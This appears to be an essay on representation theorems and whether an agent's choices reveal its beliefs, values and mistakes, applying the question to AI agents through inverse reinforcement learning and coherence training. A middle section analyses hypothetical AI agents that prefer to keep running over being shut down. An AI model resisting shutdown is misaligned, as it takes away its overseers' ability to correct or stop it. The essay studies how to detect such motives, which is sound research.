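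The lottery method earlier gave the audit a utility of 1, the bug fix 0.6 and the copy-editing 0. Suppose we instead use 2, 1.52 and 1, and describe the agent as maximising a geometric average, which means raising each number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. A coin flip between the audit and the copy-editing now scores 2^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 1.41, which is still less than the bug fix. Both descriptions rank all lotteries in the same order, because the new score is always 2 raised to the power of the old expected utility. But the bug fix is now 52 per cent of the way from the copy-editing to the audit instead of 60 per cent, so the 60 per cent figure depends on assuming that the agent takes ordinary averages.

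### Different beliefs behind the same preferences

The same thing can happen to probabilities. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, a paper from 2000, points out that preferences that fit a probability function also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume the expected-utility framework. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, give a vivid example. They replace each probability p below 1 with

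f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2.

A probability of 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 8, and 1 becomes infinity. An agent with these degrees of belief would choose exactly like an expected-utility maximiser if it weighted each utility by 1 − 1/(f + 2), because that turns f back into p.

Perhaps p and f are two scales for the same state of mind, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda accepts something like this and concludes that only comparisons such as "A is more likely than B" are real. Meacham and Weisberg object that we then can't say someone thinks A is much more likely than B. Most people would immediately choose to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but would hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence seems to explain why they hesitate only over the second choice.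 If so, evidence such as response times could help us choose between descriptions that fit the same preferences.

Savage's theorem also assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Suppose the agent can win a computing credit by betting on whether the login page has a security hole, and doesn't mind which side of the bet it gets. On Savage's assumption, the agent thinks the probability of a hole is 0.5. But it might instead think the probability is 0.8 and value a credit at 1 if there is a hole and at 4 if there isn't, perhaps because the company suspends most of its work during a security incident. Both sides of the bet are then worth 0.8. More generally, we can replace the agent's probability function p with any q that gives every state a positive probability, and the agent's ranking of acts will stay the same as long as we multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s).

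In Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem, agents have preferences between propositions. A proposition's utility is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, explain that such preferences determine the product of a proposition's probability and its utility, but not each of them separately. Here are two descriptions of an agent waiting for a patch:

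| The patch comes out | Probability 1 | Utility 1 | Probability 2 | Utility 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| On time | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Late | 0.30 | −2 | 0.15 | −4 |

We get the second description by multiplying each probability by 1 + 0.25 × utility and dividing the utility by the same number. Both descriptions give the same ranking of all propositions about the release. For example, "early or on time" has a utility of 0.86 in one and 0.71 in the other, which puts it just below "early" in both. Yet under the first description the agent thinks the patch is more likely to be on time than early, and under the second it thinks the opposite. The descriptions also differ on how bad a delay would be. This rescaling is impossible if the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have preferences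 like that.

### From a description to a state of mind

One could describe a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, Meacham and Weisberg remark, but that wouldn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and then swaps his beliefs and desires for those of his enemy Moriarty, while somehow keeping his old preferences. The theorem still assigns Holmes the same probabilities and utilities, although they no longer describe his mind. (A related problem arises when engineers infer an AI system's goals, because different goals combined with different ways of planning can produce the same behaviour.)

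So someone who wants to infer beliefs and desires from a representation theorem needs a further claim that connects the theorem's functions to those beliefs and desires. The boldest claim is that the functions describe real people's beliefs and desires. But many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save the same $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could always say that they get extra satisfaction from a good bargain. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if utility includes every impulse and habit that moves someone to act, it no longer measures what she wants.

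A weaker claim is that the functions are roughly right, but rival theories such as prospect theory predict human choices better. Another is that the functions would describe people if their preferences satisfied the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg think there is no evidence for this, since nobody has met such people and there are many ways to end up with orderly preferences. Finally, one could define "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns. That can't be false, but it gives us no reason to care about utility in this sense.

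The objections from human behaviour may not apply to AI agents, because some of them might satisfy the axioms much better than people do. But orderly preferences can still arise in many ways. An AI agent that never violates an axiom could be computing expected utilities, or it could have learned a large set of rules that happen to fit together.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Bales's remark that any behaviour maximises some utility function has a simple proof. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the proof against the argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals because they will maximise expected utility.

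Let a history be everything an agent observes and does during a run, and let a policy π be a rule that picks an action after every possible beginning of a history. Define

U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one that π picks at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π is certain to get a utility of 1, the maximum. An agent with any chance of departing from π has an expected utility below 1. So π maximises expected utility, whatever π is. (If π sometimes picks at random, we can count every action it might pick as correct.) AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground.

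This function is useless for prediction because we can't write it down without already knowing the policy. Suppose the software agent has done audits from Monday to Friday. That record perfectly fits a function that gives 1 to a history of audits every day, but it also perfectly fits one that gives 1 to a history of audits through Friday and bug fixes afterwards.

This doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result, which starts from an agent's preferences between all lotteries. Behaviour shows only what the agent did with the options it had. If we could get the twitching creature to choose between lotteries over whole histories, we might find that it doesn't care about twitching at all.

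To say something informative, we have to restrict what utility can depend on. Suppose it can depend only on the agent's final task and how much money it has left, and that more money is always better. An agent then pays a cent to swap the audit for the bug fix, another to swap the bug fix for the copy-editing, and a third to get the audit back. It could have kept the audit and the three cents, so no utility function of this kind makes its behaviour optimal. We could also require that utility adds up from daily results, with the same result worth the same amount every day. Economists who study purchases usually assume that more of a good is better, or at least that some slightly different basket would always be preferable. Otherwise, a function that gives every basket the same utility would fit any purchases.

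The observer supplies these restrictions, and they may be wrong about the agent. AI Impacts imagines an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a passenger. After a return flight she is back where she started with less money, but she isn't worried, because she wanted the trip. An observer who thinks an agent cares only about final results therefore needs evidence for that. The agent's training might provide some. If developers rewarded it only for final results, for example, training would have discouraged detours that used up resources without improving the result.

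### Could the best interpretation be all there is?

Meacham and Weisberg assume that an agent's beliefs and desires are something more than the best interpretation of the agent. Interpretationists such as David Lewis, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett disagree. They developed versions of the view that to want something is just to be a system whose best interpretation includes that desire.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain the view by imagining an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a woman, Karla, but nothing about her mind or language. The interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that make her behaviour rational and her beliefs sensible given her evidence. Lewis thought that decision theory merely organises what everyone already accepts about belief, desire and choice. He was also a functionalist, so he held that any state in Karla that plays the role of a desire for tea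 is a desire for tea.

Interpretationists have good replies to the earlier examples. The cash machine does almost nothing else that a human teller does, so calling it a teller is a poor interpretation. Attributing Moriarty's beliefs to Holmes would make little sense of Holmes's evidence or choices, so that interpretation isn't the best one. Shah's utility function is also a poor interpretation, since it only repeats the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The view also fits how we usually learn what other people want, which is from what they say and do.

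Davidson suggested how the interpreter could start without knowing Karla's language. The interpreter would watch which sentences she prefers to be true, and use the pattern to identify her expression for "not both". From there he could work out the other logical connectives, then apply Jeffrey's theory to find out which sentences she believes.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing representation theorem fails the interpreter in at least one of three ways:

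- **It leaves too much open.** Suppose Karla compares "it will snow in London and I will have a successful career" with the same sentence about Copenhagen. She may well think one is more likely, but on Jeffrey's theory her preferences don't settle which. Davidson's interpreter then can't tell which sentences she believes, so he can't work out what they mean either.
- **It doesn't apply to ordinary agents.** Savage's theorem requires preferences between acts that nobody could perform. Even in a weaker version, some act must have the same consequence whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years.
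- **It requires information the interpreter can't get.** James Joyce makes Jeffrey's probabilities unique by taking facts about which propositions the agent finds more likely as given. Richard Bradley does it by adding preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". No choice that the interpreter could offer Karla would reveal such a preference.

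Lewis and Davidson can reply that minds are sometimes indeterminate. Lewis mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson accept that some attitudes are indeterminate, but Karla may have a definite opinion about the snow that the interpreter still couldn't find.

Their argument targets the strong claim that the physical facts and the principles of interpretation together entail what Karla believes and wants. A weaker claim can be enough for someone studying an AI agent. On both descriptions of the agent waiting for the patch, it likes an early release best and a late one least. But if she wants to know how much risk the agent would accept to avoid a delay, she needs to separate its beliefs from its utilities, and she can't do that from its preferences between propositions.

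### A theorem for agents that make mistakes

Elliott tries to make the requirements realistic enough for ordinary people. The theorem covers only simple gambles with two prizes, and the agent's beliefs don't have to obey all the laws of probability. Elliott builds on Ramsey's method, which first looks for a proposition that the agent treats as an even chance. Gambles on it can show which prizes lie halfway between others, and so provide a utility scale. Elliott then measures the agent's confidence in another proposition P by where a gamble on P falls between its prizes:

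confidence in P = (U(gamble) − U(losing prize)) / (U(winning prize) − U(losing prize))

A consistent agent's valuations of gambles on P imply the same confidence in P for every pair of prizes, but a real agent's may not. If an agent values one gamble on P halfway between its prizes and another a quarter of the way up from the worse prize, Elliott records only that the agent's confidence probably lies between 0.25 and 0.5. For agents with gaps in their preferences, Elliott suggests giving each outcome the set of all values it takes across the coherent completions of those preferences.

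We still can't learn about the agent's mind from the theorem alone. Elliott adds the premises that the agent evaluates these gambles by something like expected utility, and that its beliefs and utilities have the form the theorem assumes. Both premises are empirical. The observer also has to know in advance which propositions the agent has beliefs about. Elliott doubts that preferences alone determine beliefs, because beliefs also depend on perception and reasoning. With an AI agent, an observer could look at how it bets and also check whether it becomes more confident that a security hole exists when it reads a bug report.

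### Finding values in the pattern

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading of preferences and utilities, even for people who want to know what motivates an agent.

Thoma's example is someone who usually drinks coffee in the morning but has tea before important meetings. "She prefers coffee" doesn't fit all her choices. As with the dinner guest's apples, a consistent ordering has to rank more specific outcomes, such as drinking coffee when there is no meeting, there is plenty left and she isn't late. But she may never have formed an attitude to anything so specific. On most mornings she just wants a coffee. She chooses as she does because she likes the taste of coffee and doesn't want to be nervous in meetings. Neither reason appears as such in the ordering, so we have to infer them from the pattern.

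Likewise, a utility function might give a high number to "a full audit of the payment page on a quiet Tuesday". We can't tell from this number whether the software agent cares about security, payments or finishing long tasks. To find out, we would compare the numbers it gives to many outcomes that differ in these respects.

Defenders of the mental reading could object that the agent must weigh its concerns somewhere, and that the result is a preference in their sense. Thoma replies that the weighing could lead straight to a choice, and that adding a mental state in between explains nothing more. This reply is persuasive when nobody can look inside the agent. But researchers can examine an AI agent's internal computations, and if they found a single overall score for each option that reliably controlled its choices, they would have a good reason to include that mental state in their explanation.

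### Training a model to be coherent

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), an MIT working paper, proposes using representation theorems to test and train language models. Some of these theorems give the exact conditions under which a finite set of choices fits some probability function, some utility function or both. Developers could therefore invent choice problems, collect a model's answers and penalise inconsistency, without deciding what the model should believe or want.

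For beliefs, the penalty is the guaranteed profit, per dollar staked, from the best Dutch book against the model. Suppose the model gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. Someone could sell it two tickets for 30 cents each, one paying 50 cents if it rains and one paying 50 cents if it doesn't. The seller collects 60 cents and pays out 50 either way, so the penalty is 0.1.

For purchases, the penalty depends on how far we would have to shrink the model's budgets before its choices stopped contradicting each other. Suppose the model has $10 to spend on audits and bug fixes. When audits cost $2 and fixes $1, it buys four audits and two fixes. When the prices are reversed, it buys two audits and four fixes. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so each basket is revealed preferred to the other. The contradiction disappears if we count only baskets costing less than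 80 per cent of the budget as alternatives, so the penalty is 0.2. A third penalty tests whether one probability function and one utility function together fit the model's investments. Andrews knows of no such test on a language model.

Andrews emphasises that a model could pass all these tests with terrible beliefs and goals. It could also pass the purchase test without weighing any options. A spreadsheet that always spends half its budget on each of two goods gets a perfect score, because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. So it isn't very revealing that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 out of 1 in tests with two goods, which Andrews cites from a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues.

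Training for coherence would also weaken coherence as evidence of values. If a model's choices fit a single utility function across very different problems without any training for consistency, one natural explanation is that a state inside the model guides them. Researchers who fit utilities to language models' answers often reason this way. Once developers penalise inconsistency, they should expect consistent answers on problems like those used in training, whether or not such a state exists. The penalty might still create one, since evaluating outcomes uniformly may be the easiest way to stay consistent across millions of problems. To find out, developers would have to test whether the same utility function predicts the model's choices on kinds of problems they left out of training.

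They would also have to vary the role the model plays. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role. A model trained this way could be perfectly coherent as a shopper and as an investor while maximising different utility functions in the two roles.

If the model had gaps in its preferences before training, the penalty would push it to fill them, but wouldn't favour any particular way of filling them. Suppose developers took two copies of a model that had no preference between audits and bug fixes, and trained each on a different random set of choice problems. One copy might come to favour audits and the other bug fixes, and both could end up with a penalty of zero.

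## Can choices separate values from beliefs, mistakes and means?

Suppose the software agent always takes the audit over the bug fix, and a single utility function fits all its choices. It may still not value audits. It may wrongly believe that the payment page has a security hole. It may want working software but be bad at planning for it. Or it may do audits only because they lead to something else it wants. Its choices so far could be the same in all these cases.

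### Acting on false beliefs

Hausman argues that nobody can infer preferences from choices without information about beliefs. Someone may prefer x to y and still take y because she wrongly thinks x isn't available. Beck repeats an example of Thoma's in which Sam eats wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably be wrong about what she chooses to eat next. Similarly, an AI agent might delete customer records by running a script that it believes will archive them.

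Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, wanted to abandon the notion of revealed preference, and thought that games showed the problem with it most clearly. Suppose the software agent submits a patch, which a human reviewer then accepts or rejects. The agent cannot choose between acceptance and rejection, so on a strict behavioural reading it has no preference between them. But the patch it submits may well depend on how much it wants acceptance and on what it expects the reviewer to do.

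The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies in *Objects of revealed preference* that Savage's theory already allows for uncertainty about the options. If you aren't sure whether the apple in front of you is made of wax, taking it is a gamble that gets you a real apple in some states of the world and a wax one in others. The probabilities you assign to those states capture your doubts.

Suppose you value a real apple at 1, a banana at 0.6 and a wax apple at 0. You will choose an apple that might be wax over the banana only if you are more than 60 per cent sure that it is real. If you take the banana, you may suspect the apple is wax, or you may like bananas better. Describing the options as gambles allows for both explanations, but an observer can't tell from the choice alone which is right.

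Schwarz thinks a different problem remains. To write down the gamble, the observer needs a description of your action that fits every state you consider possible. "Taking an apple" doesn't work, because it rules out the possibility that the thing is wax. "Taking the thing that looks like an apple" works unless you also think there is a small chance that your arms have just become paralysed. In that state you can't take anything, and Schwarz doesn't know what description would cover it.

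A representation theorem starts from a ranking of acts, but the observer has to know something about the agent's beliefs before she can even list the acts correctly. If the agent is a language model, she has to know how it interprets the sentences that describe its options. The model might take "shut down" to mean a pause until tomorrow, or permanent deletion.

### When are two options the same?

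Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, discuss two of Sen's examples along with older ones by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa:

- A guest takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple. If there had been two apples, he would have taken an apple, but he thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind.
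- A woman accepts a man's invitation to coffee when the alternative is going home. When he adds that they could also smoke marijuana, she goes home.
- A diner orders fish when the menu offers only steak and fish. When the waiter adds that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, the diner orders steak.

Adding an option reverses the choice between two others, as with the dinner guest's apples. None of these people seems irrational once we know their reasons.

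Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the reasons differ. The guest follows a rule about the menu itself, since nobody can say what "the last apple" is without looking at the tray. The diner wants a good steak and has learned from experience that only good restaurants serve snails. The woman has likewise learned something about the man. So the restaurant and coffee examples are about beliefs. An AI agent could similarly prefer the bug fix to the audit until the company adds "take the payment page offline" to the list, which suggests that someone suspects a break-in.

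The usual reply is to describe the options more fully. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that examples like Sen's leave out features that belong in the description. With those features included, the guest consistently prefers apples to pears, and pears to the last apple on the tray.

This reply limits what the observer can predict, and how much depends on the detail she adds to the options. If she counts a task as a different option on every menu, she can no longer predict choices from new menus. Schwarz goes further and points out that someone might prefer an apple to a banana only on a Monday afternoon in Paris. If the observer includes every such detail, no option ever comes up twice.

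Economists often avoid this by assuming that people care only about the goods they get. Schwarz objects that this misrepresents people who also care about, say, what they leave for others. Hausman argues that preferences satisfying all the economists' axioms would have to rank complete states of the world. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one, for example, depends on his dinner, his diet and how likely the ice cream is to drip on his suit. Hausman thinks that nobody has such a complete ranking and that economists use it as an idealisation.

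Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a middle position, treating apples from two different trays as the same option unless the trays differ in a way that matters to the agent's criterion. For the polite guest, each fruit then has only two versions, the last of its kind on the tray or not the last, so his choices can contradict each other again. For example, no strict ordering fits if he takes an apple from a tray with two apples and two pears, and a pear from a tray with three of each.

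But the observer has to know about the guest's manners before she can decide which trays to treat alike. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore think that redescribing the options removes the inconsistency without answering Sen. Thoma suggests redescribing the options without referring to motives, by including a feature whenever the agent would choose differently depending on whether it believed the feature was present. Beck replies that these are just the features the agent's motives respond to, so the observer is still using information about motives. She can test a feature by varying it and watching the choices, but she can't test every feature, and she will usually pick which ones to try based on ideas about what the agent wants.

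### The same behaviour from opposite values

Even if the observer knows exactly what the agent believes and how it sees its options, the agent may be choosing badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how serious this problem is. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn what people want by watching them, but its argument applies to any agent.

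They describe an agent with three mathematical objects:

- A policy π, which picks an action in every situation.
- A reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. It stands for what the agent wants.
- A planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

A planner p and a reward function R explain the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so she can predict everything the agent will do.

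Suppose the software agent has just two actions, an audit and a bug fix. It does an audit on ordinary days and a bug fix when a customer has reported a bug. Here are three explanations:

| Planner | Reward on ordinary days | Reward after a bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | Audit 1, fix 0 | Audit 0, fix 1 |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | Audit −1, fix 0 | Audit 0, fix −1 |
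| Follows a fixed schedule and ignores reward | Audit 0, fix 0 | Audit 0, fix 0 |

The three rows describe agents that would behave in exactly the same way. The agent in the top row always gets what it wants, the one in the middle row wants the opposite and fails every time, and the one in the bottom row wants nothing in particular.

Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, because each planner would still reproduce the whole policy when paired with a suitable reward function. The planner that ignores reward works with any reward function, so every reward function is compatible with every policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after a family of theorems showing that no method of learning works well without assumptions about what it is learning.

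The result matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's values. Suppose engineers build a successor to do what the agent really wants. The successor's regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward its own policy earns. On an ordinary day, it could do an audit worth −1 when a bug fix would have been worth 1, a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, its average regret in the worst case is still 1. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a more general theorem, used by Armstrong and Mindermann, that every policy has at least half the maximum possible regret under some reward function.

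### Why not choose the simplest explanation?

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They argue that by this measure the strange explanations do very well:

1. Any planner and reward function that explain the agent's behaviour also produce its policy, because one can simply apply the planner to the reward function. So a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
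2. Given a program for the policy, a few extra lines produce the planner that follows the policy and ignores reward. A few lines also produce the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, a close relative of the trivial utility function. Putting a minus sign in front of the planner and the reward gives the perfectly bad agent.
3. So all three explanations are about as short as any explanation can be.

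Even if someone found the planner and reward function that best match our judgments about a person, negating both would give another explanation of about the same length for the same behavior, in which the person wants the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones, because it has to include exactly how a person's reasoning goes wrong. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include how much of each price was bias. People disagree about this, and the same person may answer differently on different days.

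One could object that the same reasoning would make physics impossible. A list of everything that happens also fits all the data, but scientists don't accept it as a law. The shortest program for an agent's behaviour may also contain a goal and a flawed way of pursuing it, in which case the strange explanations would be slightly longer. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so ten extra bits would make an explanation about a thousand times less likely.

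This objection has some force against the planner that ignores reward. It has less against the minus signs, because whether "pick the highest" or "pick the lowest" takes more bits depends on the programming language, and most languages treat them alike. (Armstrong and Mindermann also concede that in a sufficiently odd language, the sensible explanation could be the shortest of all.)

The comparison with physics also leaves out the purpose of the explanation. An observer who only wants to predict the agent can use any of the three rows in the table, since they all predict the same actions. The blog post *preferences as an instinctive stance* says that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, not to predict them better. For that purpose, the choice between a reward function and its negative is crucial.

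### Assumptions that pick out one reward

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

A common one in machine learning is that people choose noisily but tend towards the better option. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to

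exp(β × expected utility of c).

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the option with the highest utility. With two options whose utilities differ by 1 and β = 2, the agent picks the better one about 88 per cent of the time. But a β of −2 with the utilities reversed predicts the same choices. Researchers rule this out by assuming that β is positive. The assumption is natural and easy to overlook, but without it, the scores that statisticians fit to an agent's choices could just as well rank its options from worst to best.

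If the observer also assumes that the agent plans perfectly, she can learn a great deal. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann summarise, divide the remaining uncertainty in two. Some of it concerns only the zero point and unit of the reward scale, and is harmless because these are arbitrary, as they are for utilities. The rest comes from seeing the agent in too few environments. If every audit comes with a written report, for example, the observer can't tell whether the agent wants the audit or the report, but she could find out by offering reports without audits. She could remove this second kind of uncertainty entirely by watching a perfect planner under every possible set of rules for what each action leads to.

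Real agents don't plan perfectly, and some researchers have tried to learn the mistakes and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one attempt that starts with a noisily rational planner and then adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases. The starting point keeps the method from ending up with a strange explanation of the agent's behavior.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more principled assumption, resource rationality, under which many apparent mistakes are sensible ways of using limited time and computing power. People act out of habit, for example, because planning is slow. The assumption would count against the perfectly bad planner, which uses the computation needed to find the best action and then takes the worst. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think resource rationality may therefore avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

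The idea that an agent uses its resources well is still an assumption about its planner, and the case for it comes from research on people. A language model may make mistakes that save it no effort, such as favouring the first option in a list because its training happened to reward that. An observer who assumed the model used its resources well might explain the habit by attributing to the model a value it does not have.

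### Rewards for means

Even a correct reward function may not show what an agent wants for its own sake. Suppose the software agent can fix a bug only after writing a test for it, and compare two reward functions:

| Event | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fixes the bug | 1 | 0.6 |
| Stops after the test without fixing the bug | 0 | −0.4 |

Every run that ends with a fix is worth 1 in total under both functions, and every other run is worth 0, so a perfect planner would make the same choices with either. In a technique called reward shaping, engineers use rewards like those in the second function to help a system learn which steps lead to its goal. The 0.4 only marks progress towards the fix, though someone who found it might think that the agent values tests for their own sake.

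A change in the rules would distinguish the two functions. If a fault deleted every test each night, an agent with reward function 2 could collect 0.4 a day by writing a new one, while an agent with reward function 1 would have no reason to write any. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that AI researchers use "reward" to mean what is desirable in itself, what is useful as a means, goals, and signals that help an animal learn. The confusion is easy to miss because the same mathematics works equally well for all four.

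Some facts about value may not affect choices. Rabin and a co-author (2008) argue that choices alone can never show which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational people. If every option on a menu gets worse by the same amount, a person will still choose the same one. They think economists always need further assumptions or other data, such as measures of happiness.

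### Three agents that would rather keep running

Three hypothetical AI agents all rank "keep running" above "shut down". One values running for its own sake. Another values finishing its current task, which it can't do if it is off. The third is a language model that reproduces a character from its training text, a computer in a science-fiction story that fights to stay on. We assume that all three see their options correctly and act on what they want without mistakes. The table shows how they would respond to some new choices.

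| Choice | Values running | Values its task | Plays the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run or shut down, with the task half done | Run | Run | Run |
| Lose some speed or shut down, with the task half done | Lose speed | Lose speed | Lose speed |
| Run idle or shut down, with the task finished and no more to come | Run | No preference | Run |
| Run with the task cancelled, or shut down while another system finishes it | Run | Shut down | Run |
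| Run or shut down, with the task half done and a prompt that evokes an obedient machine | Run | Run | Shut down |

An observer can't tell the agents apart from the top two choices, or from thousands of others like them, because running is the only way to get the task done. She could use such choices to build a complete ordering with precise utilities and still not know which agent she was observing. The next two choices separate running from finishing the task, so she can use them to identify the agent that values its task. The last choice changes only the character.

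These tests can go wrong. If "another system" is a copy of the agent, an agent that values running might count the copy as itself and agree to shut down. Such an agent might also answer as the obedient machine would if it thinks nothing depends on its answer. And the character could be a ship's computer devoted to its mission, which would behave like the agent that values its task as long as the story stayed the same.

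An agent could also have more than one of these values. Suppose it gains a from running and b from having the task finished. It has a probability p of finishing the task if it keeps running, and another system has a probability q of finishing it if the agent shuts down. The agent will keep running if

a + b × p > b × q, which means that a/b > q − p.

Suppose the agent has an even chance of finishing the task, so p = 0.5. The observer gradually raises q, and the agent agrees to shut down once q passes 0.8. It seems to value running about 0.3 times as much as finishing, so a = 0.3. But this assumes that the agent believes what she tells it. If it is sceptical and treats her 0.8 as 0.5, then a is zero, and her mistake about its beliefs would lead her to conclude that it values running for its own sake when it doesn't.

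She also can't be sure that the agent values finishing the task for its own sake. It might want to finish only because it expects praise from its users. To check, she could offer it a chance to finish a task that nobody will ever see. If it still wants to finish, she has ruled out praise but not every other purpose, and she can only test the purposes she thinks of.

Habits make this harder because they can look like final values. An agent that learned to keep running because that helped it finish tasks might now do so automatically, even after its task is done, just as an agent that values running for its own sake would. If an agent keeps making a choice after it stops serving a particular purpose, that is good evidence that the purpose is not its current reason, but the choice could come from either a final value or a habit.

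### Preferences built from reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, health or beauty. A preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another, not why. An observer who doesn't know the reasons is unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new options in a way that the person would accept.

One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to her. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, in a way that may depend on the context. Finally, she decides using the resulting ordering, which may still have gaps. An observer who completes the ordering is therefore guessing the result of a weighing that the person may never have done.

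In the shutdown example, the agents' different evaluations happen to produce the same ordering. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information to recover such evaluations. For example, judging whether an action was helpful requires much more than a score for each option, because it involves working out what someone else was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it.

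Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model is about people, and they don't claim that people go through all three stages every time. People can act from habit, relying on the stored results of earlier evaluations without thinking about the values behind them. An AI agent may not have separate evaluations at all. The language model that plays a character might produce the character's answer about shutdown without weighing anything, although the character has reasons.

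### Evidence beyond the choices

An observer can try to measure an agent's beliefs separately, and some researchers now estimate language models' beliefs and preferences side by side. In the shutdown experiment, she could ask the agent how likely the other system is to finish the task, or offer it bets on the outcome. If its answers match its bets and change sensibly with new evidence, she has a reason to treat them as its beliefs. But a bet reveals a belief only if the agent wants to win it, and an answer does so only if the agent is trying to be accurate. She therefore still needs an assumption about its motives, though a much weaker one than she would need to infer both its beliefs and its values from its choices about shutdown.

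Varied environments can separate a value from things that normally accompany it, as the shutdown choices do. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Bob could beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because her hand is so strong. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help to show which it was, but only if we assume that she pursues her goal sensibly. Without that assumption, a perfectly bad player who loves Bob would look the same as a good player who wants his money.

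An AI agent's training history offers evidence that we rarely have about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend reasoning about AI systems from how developers build and train them. Suppose developers trained an agent on thousands of tasks and ended each run as soon as the task was finished. The agent had to keep running to finish each task, so it could have come to value either running or finishing. If many runs let the agent idle afterwards, and idling lowered its reward, it is less likely to have come to value running for its own sake. For the agent that plays a character, developers could train a second model without stories about computers that resist shutdown. If this model accepted shutdown, that would suggest the stories caused the preference, but it would not show what the preference had since become in the original model.

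Internal states are the most direct evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both make the same decision in this hand, but anyone who reads the code can see which Alice wants to win the money and which wants to lose it. To tell them apart, though, the reader has to trust that a variable named "chance of winning" represents Alice's chance of winning.

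Neural networks don't have named variables, so researchers have to work out what their internal states represent. Suppose they find a state in the shutdown-averse agent that seems to record whether its task is finished. They could set it to "finished" in the middle of a task and see whether the agent still tries to keep running. This would remove finishing the task as a reason to keep running, without anyone having to persuade the agent that the task was done. But the state might instead record whether the user seems satisfied, in which case an agent that stopped resisting shutdown might have been trying to win approval rather than finish the task.

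## How is a complete ordering built from a language model's answers?

A language model will compare almost any two outcomes that a researcher can describe in a sentence, so it can supply far more comparisons than any shopper could. In the 2025 paper *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety and two American universities collected thousands of comparisons from each of 23 models, none newer than 2024. They fitted a utility function to each model's answers and concluded that large models have coherent value systems.

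### A bell curve for every outcome

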